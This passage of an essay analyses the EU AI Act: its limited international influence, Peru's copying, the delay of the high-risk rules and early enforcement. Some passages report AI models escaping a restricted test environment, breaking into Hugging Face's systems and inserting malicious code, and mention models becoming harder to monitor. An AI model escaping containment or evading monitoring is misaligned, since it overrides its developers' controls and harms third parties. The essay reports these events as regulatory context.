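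Norway is adopting the Act because it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take on much of the EU's market law by treaty, so its adoption is weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Switzerland, which is not a member, decided to adjust its existing laws and follow the Council of Europe's AI convention instead.

CEPA attributes the weak response to the Act's complexity and to the costs it imposes on companies before they have sold anything. It also says that many governments expect more benefit than harm from AI, whereas nearly all already agreed that privacy needed protection. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* adds that countries now want their own AI models, trained on their own languages, so they are less willing to take rules from elsewhere. US politics also matters. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first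 day back in office in January 2025, and his administration has opposed European digital rules.

So far, Engler's forecast has been more accurate than Siegmann and Anderljung's, at least on legislation. But they predicted only that parts of the Act would spread, and several governments have taken up the idea of risk tiers.

### When a similar law is evidence of influence

The clearest case of copying is Peru, which had passed its general law first. Its regulation, Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), divides uses of AI into prohibited, high-risk and acceptable. It bans manipulative systems and those that predict crimes from a person's profile, and its high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring. It took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies in stages over several years, according to the law firm Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento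 sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

The wording of Peru's rules shows the Act's influence more clearly than their similar categories do. The drafters usually call an individual a "persona natural", but in the passages on predicting crime and inferring emotions they switch to "persona física", the term in the Act's Spanish version. Their exception for medical and safety uses of emotion recognition also matches the Act's Spanish text almost word for word. Peru's rules do differ from the Act in some ways. They only class systems that infer emotions at work or in schools as high-risk, while the EU bans them. Peru's supervising department also has to refer breaches to other authorities, so companies have less to fear from breaking the rules there than in the EU.

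Most similarities between AI laws are much harder to interpret. Peru's 2023 law defines an AI system in nearly the same terms as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did in 2019. The EU later also based its definition on the OECD's, so the Peruvian and EU laws can resemble each other without either having influenced the other. A government that now requires labels on deepfakes might be following the EU, or China, which required them earlier, or it might be responding to a problem with deepfakes at home.

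California's 2025 law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26, so California probably took the figure from there. The EU's draft of 28 November 2023, a month after Biden's order, had the same figure. The drafters may have borrowed it from the order, although a shared round number is weak evidence of that.

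Crum would expect borrowing in both directions. He sees the Act as one experiment among several, in a world where no regulator yet knows what works. Governments watch each other, copy what seems useful and keep their own priorities, which political scientists call experimentalist governance. He argues that the Act itself fits this description because it leaves many standards open and regulates high-risk uses and general-purpose models quite differently. He thought other countries might well copy its outright bans, which are among its few concrete rules, and Peru has since done so.

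Crum's account fits the record better than a strong Brussels effect does, but it is harder to disprove because almost any mixture of copying and divergence would count as mutual learning. It can also understate the EU's role, since Peru's drafters had the EU's text and nothing suggests that the EU's drafters had Peru's.

### What companies did

Companies can spread EU rules even where no legislature copies them. The best available test of this is the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

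Most of the leading American developers signed the European code while their own government was hostile to European regulation. But the Act binds them in the EU whether they sign or not. There is a Brussels effect only if they also follow the same rules where the Act does not apply. They probably do for safety testing, because a company tests a model before release and then sells the same model in many countries. It is less clear that the EU caused this testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, and AI companies helped draft the code, so some of it describes what they were already doing.

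*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that critics dismissed the effect too soon. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that mention the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and more of these are in the United States than in any other country. The article attributes this to the Act's reach beyond the EU and to its fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches.

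The figure is less impressive than it seems, because the article does not give the number of companies that mention the Act. If 300 of the 3,000 did, the foreign ones would make up about 5 per cent of the sample. A company may also mention the Act only to warn investors about the cost of complying in Europe. A company that followed the Act's rules on record-keeping or human oversight for customers in, say, Texas, where the Act does not require it, would be better evidence.

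## What critics said and how the Act has been applied

The best-known critics in December 2023 objected to the law itself and did not dispute that the EU had been first. President Macron and the technology industry thought it unwise to be first, while human rights groups thought the Act left police and border authorities too much freedom. Criticism of von der Leyen's own words came mostly in 2026, after the EU had postponed a large part of the Act.

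### Reactions to the deal

In Toulouse on 11 December 2023, Macron said that Europe could regulate faster and harder than its competitors but would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, the Financial Times reported. He added that Britain would have no such rules for foundation models. Macron had a stake in the matter, because his government had just failed to secure what it sought in the three-country paper and Mistral would have gained from lighter rules.

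A shortage of European models is a poor reason to leave models unregulated, because a faulty American model can harm people in Europe as easily as a French one, and the Act covers both. Macron's argument about competition was stronger, since documentation and testing are a heavier burden for a young company than for Google. Vestager answered him in the same newspaper at the end of the month, saying the Act would help innovation and research by making the market predictable, which was also von der Leyen's argument about legal certainty.

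DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, questioned the cost of the deal. Its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, expected companies to spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers. In an estimate published with its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected the requirements to cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, and compliance checks to cost another 3,000 to 7,500. The total is between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's price. A firm that sells many copies of one system could absorb this more easily than a firm that builds to order. The estimate predates the rules for general-purpose models.

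CCIA Europe complained that speed had prevailed over quality. That complaint has proved justified, because the negotiators set dates for the high-risk rules without knowing when the technical standards would be ready.

Amnesty International objected mainly to police use of facial recognition. The Act bans the police from using it live in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of crimes such as trafficking, preventing an imminent attack and locating suspects in serious cases. Amnesty had wanted a full ban and called the outcome a devastating precedent for the world. Parliament's negotiators replied that the exceptions were narrow and that a court would have to authorise each use beforehand. Amnesty also pointed out that European companies could still export systems that the Act bans at home, such as those for social scoring.

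The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which campaigns on migration, objected that the Act created separate, weaker rules for borders and policing. The Act's text supports this objection. It bans software that infers emotions at work and in schools, but lets asylum offices use the same software, classing it as high-risk. Police and migration authorities also register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. The coalition's case has become stronger since the EU postponed the high-risk rules, because the duties on accuracy and human oversight do not yet apply to these systems.

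### The Paris speech of February 2025

At the AI Action Summit, which Macron hosted in Paris on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen gave the AI Act only a few sentences (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She described its purpose as providing one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, an argument she had not made in her December 2023 statement. She then said "we have to cut red tape" and promised to do so.

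She did not call the Act a first or a model for others, and used superlatives only for investment. She said the 10 billion euros going into "AI factories", which give start-ups and scientists access to supercomputers, was the largest public investment in AI in the world, and that a new investment plan would be the world's largest public-private partnership for trustworthy AI. The plan aimed to raise 200 billion euros. Companies and investors had pledged 150 billion, and the EU's own initiative was to supply the other 50 billion.

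"Red tape" can mean forms and duplicate reports or the duties themselves, and she named no rule that she wanted to drop. But in its work programme, published the same day, the Commission listed a proposed AI liability directive for withdrawal. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards turn these requirements into procedures a company can follow, and the law presumes that a company following the standards complies. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The first standard, on quality management,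 appeared in October 2026, and the bodies were still working on the rest.

Governments were also losing enthusiasm. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in 2025, and Germany voiced concern about the Act's effect on European AI, The EU AI Act Newsletter reported. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation to amend the Act. The high-risk rules would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that would make those two dates fixed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*.

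Negotiators then failed to agree in the spring, mainly over machinery and medical devices, as The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported on 4 May. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, according to the European Parliament. Abstentions rose from 23 on its negotiating position to 174 on the final compromise, which had therefore lost some support. The Council followed on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The research service says that the two institutions adopted the regulation on 29 May, but it probably meant 29 June, since neither had held its final vote by the earlier date.

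The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August. Five weeks before that date, a company selling recruitment software still could not be sure whether it had to comply that summer or sixteen months later. This uncertainty weakens von der Leyen's claim that the Act "provides legal certainty", though the timetable has become clearer since the dates were fixed.

| Rules | Date under the 2024 text | Date now |
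|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
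| Ban on "nudifier" tools | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Makers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Besides changing dates, the Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and left the Commission to add AI requirements under the separate machinery law. The Commission can now also limit how the Act applies to medical devices, toys and lifts where the law for that product already has similar AI requirements. The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning tools that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

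Some critics think that the Omnibus loosened the law too much, but the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it did too little. She objects that the law itself demands too much of high-risk systems. The changes were "more cosmetic than real", she wrote, and Brussels had only gained time. Parliament partly conceded her point when it presented the survival of the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach as a merit. If the problem is missing standards, a delay is sensible as long as the standards arrive. But Raposo is right that companies will face almost the same demands in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026.

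### "A crucial piece": the address of September 2026

In her State of the Union address of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*). Three years earlier, she had told Parliament that the Act was a blueprint for the whole world. The 2026 wording presents the Act as one part of a larger effort, and the rest of the passage was about international cooperation, with Canada and the United Kingdom named as partners for evaluating models, verification and early warning. Neither country has a law like the AI Act, so she was no longer treating copies of the Act as the way to spread safety rules.

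She described a danger from the most advanced models, citing AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She added that company chiefs themselves wanted to slow down on "self-recursive" models, presumably those that help to build their successors. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. She said she would bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission's list of quotations and plans from the address, also includes this initiative.

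The phrase came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026), he had urged competing laboratories four days earlier to let outside evaluators work inside them and to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied his rhetoric "almost wholesale". This criticism of her wording is fair as far as the phrase goes, but borrowing a warning does not make it false. She had also relied on developers' warnings in 2023, when she read out the statement on extinction.

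The change in her view of the companies' role matters more. At Bletchley Park, she had wanted public authorities with the power to intervene to back up self-regulation. Now she offered to support what the industry was already trying to do. As Stanciuc noted, she leads a regulator that already has enforcement powers over the same models. Tomas Rudl (2026) took a harder line in *Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz*, arguing that democracies must rein in the AI companies as well as the technology.

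Bram Vranken of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails when the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". His criticism fits the high-risk rules better than the rules for frontier models, which she was speaking about, because the Omnibus did not change those models' duties or the date of enforcement. Von der Leyen (2026) was also open about the simplification, saying in the same speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address*, that the Commission's twelve omnibus proposals were cutting administrative costs by around 17 billion euros a year. In a report on its year that accompanied the speech, the Commission said in its defence that it had listened to businesses and made it easier for them to operate across Europe. That explains why it simplified rules in general, but does not answer Vranken's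 complaint about whose advice it took.

She also belatedly answered Macron's 2023 objection, saying that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". She more or less accepted his premise but denied that it mattered, because Europe could profit by using AI in hospitals, farming and factories. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, but it was less sudden than that. At the Paris summit she had already said that Europe should focus on putting AI to use, although she also promised computing centres for training very large models. Sceptical members of Parliament responded with the old objection that most of the leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

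Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, welcomed von der Leyen's directness about the risks. But he told Soares and Jahangir that she had not explained what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control.

### Enforcement and the Hugging Face breach

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, examine the models and order changes. It can fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, as reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

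Before these powers took effect, some members of Parliament doubted that the Commission would use the law fully. In March 2025, they complained that a draft of the code of practice presented mandatory duties, including testing models for large-scale discrimination, as "entirely voluntary", according to Fortune (2025). They suspected the Commission of trying to please the Trump administration. The final code requires signatories to assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It puts discrimination in a broader group of risks that they must consider.

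The Act faced its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Some politicians saw such dangers as proof that the Act had been right. In September, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could go rogue, Michael McNamara, who had steered the Omnibus through Parliament, said that the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario". Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, added that Europe must now enforce the duties fully. LaCasse reports both remarks in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*.

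McNamara's claim is too strong if it is meant to include the breach. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Testing "in real world conditions" is an exception, but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. However, the Act also requires makers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that may stem from a model's *development*, and OpenAI already had such models on the European market. A regulator could argue that OpenAI's duties for those models cover how it develops and tests them, but would struggle to extend that to a model OpenAI had never released. The breach also happened before the Commission's powers took effect.

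On 27 September 2026, the New York Times published an article by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, based on more than 20 interviews, about how governments were falling behind AI. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises their finding on Europe: an Act once hailed as a blueprint has become a cautionary tale because of delays to the high-risk rules, fears about competitiveness, and shortages of staff and money. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. Von der Leyen used the word "blueprint" in 2023, but so did others, and the article criticises the law and how the EU has carried it out. It also reported that she and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because of the economic and geopolitical harm to be expected if other countries did not follow.

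Axel Voss belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, so his criticism of the law's enforcement and her speech is harder to dismiss as partisan. He told a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's way of working did not suit such a fast-changing technology. He thought her speech lacked ambition on digital policy and that the Commission had neglected AI liability, the subject of the directive it had dropped. He complained about enforcement less than two months after the powers took effect, which is early to judge a regulator. The small size of the safety unit is a better reason for concern, because the Commission had known since 2024 when its powers would start.

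Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the Act as a strong basis for dealing with dangerous AI agents. She argued that pro-innovation regulation also builds the trust that innovation needs, and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules while seeking an international agreement. President Trump opposes such an agreement and has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that in November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time.

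That month, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, then urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used in training, so the EU needs its own means of checking those declarations.
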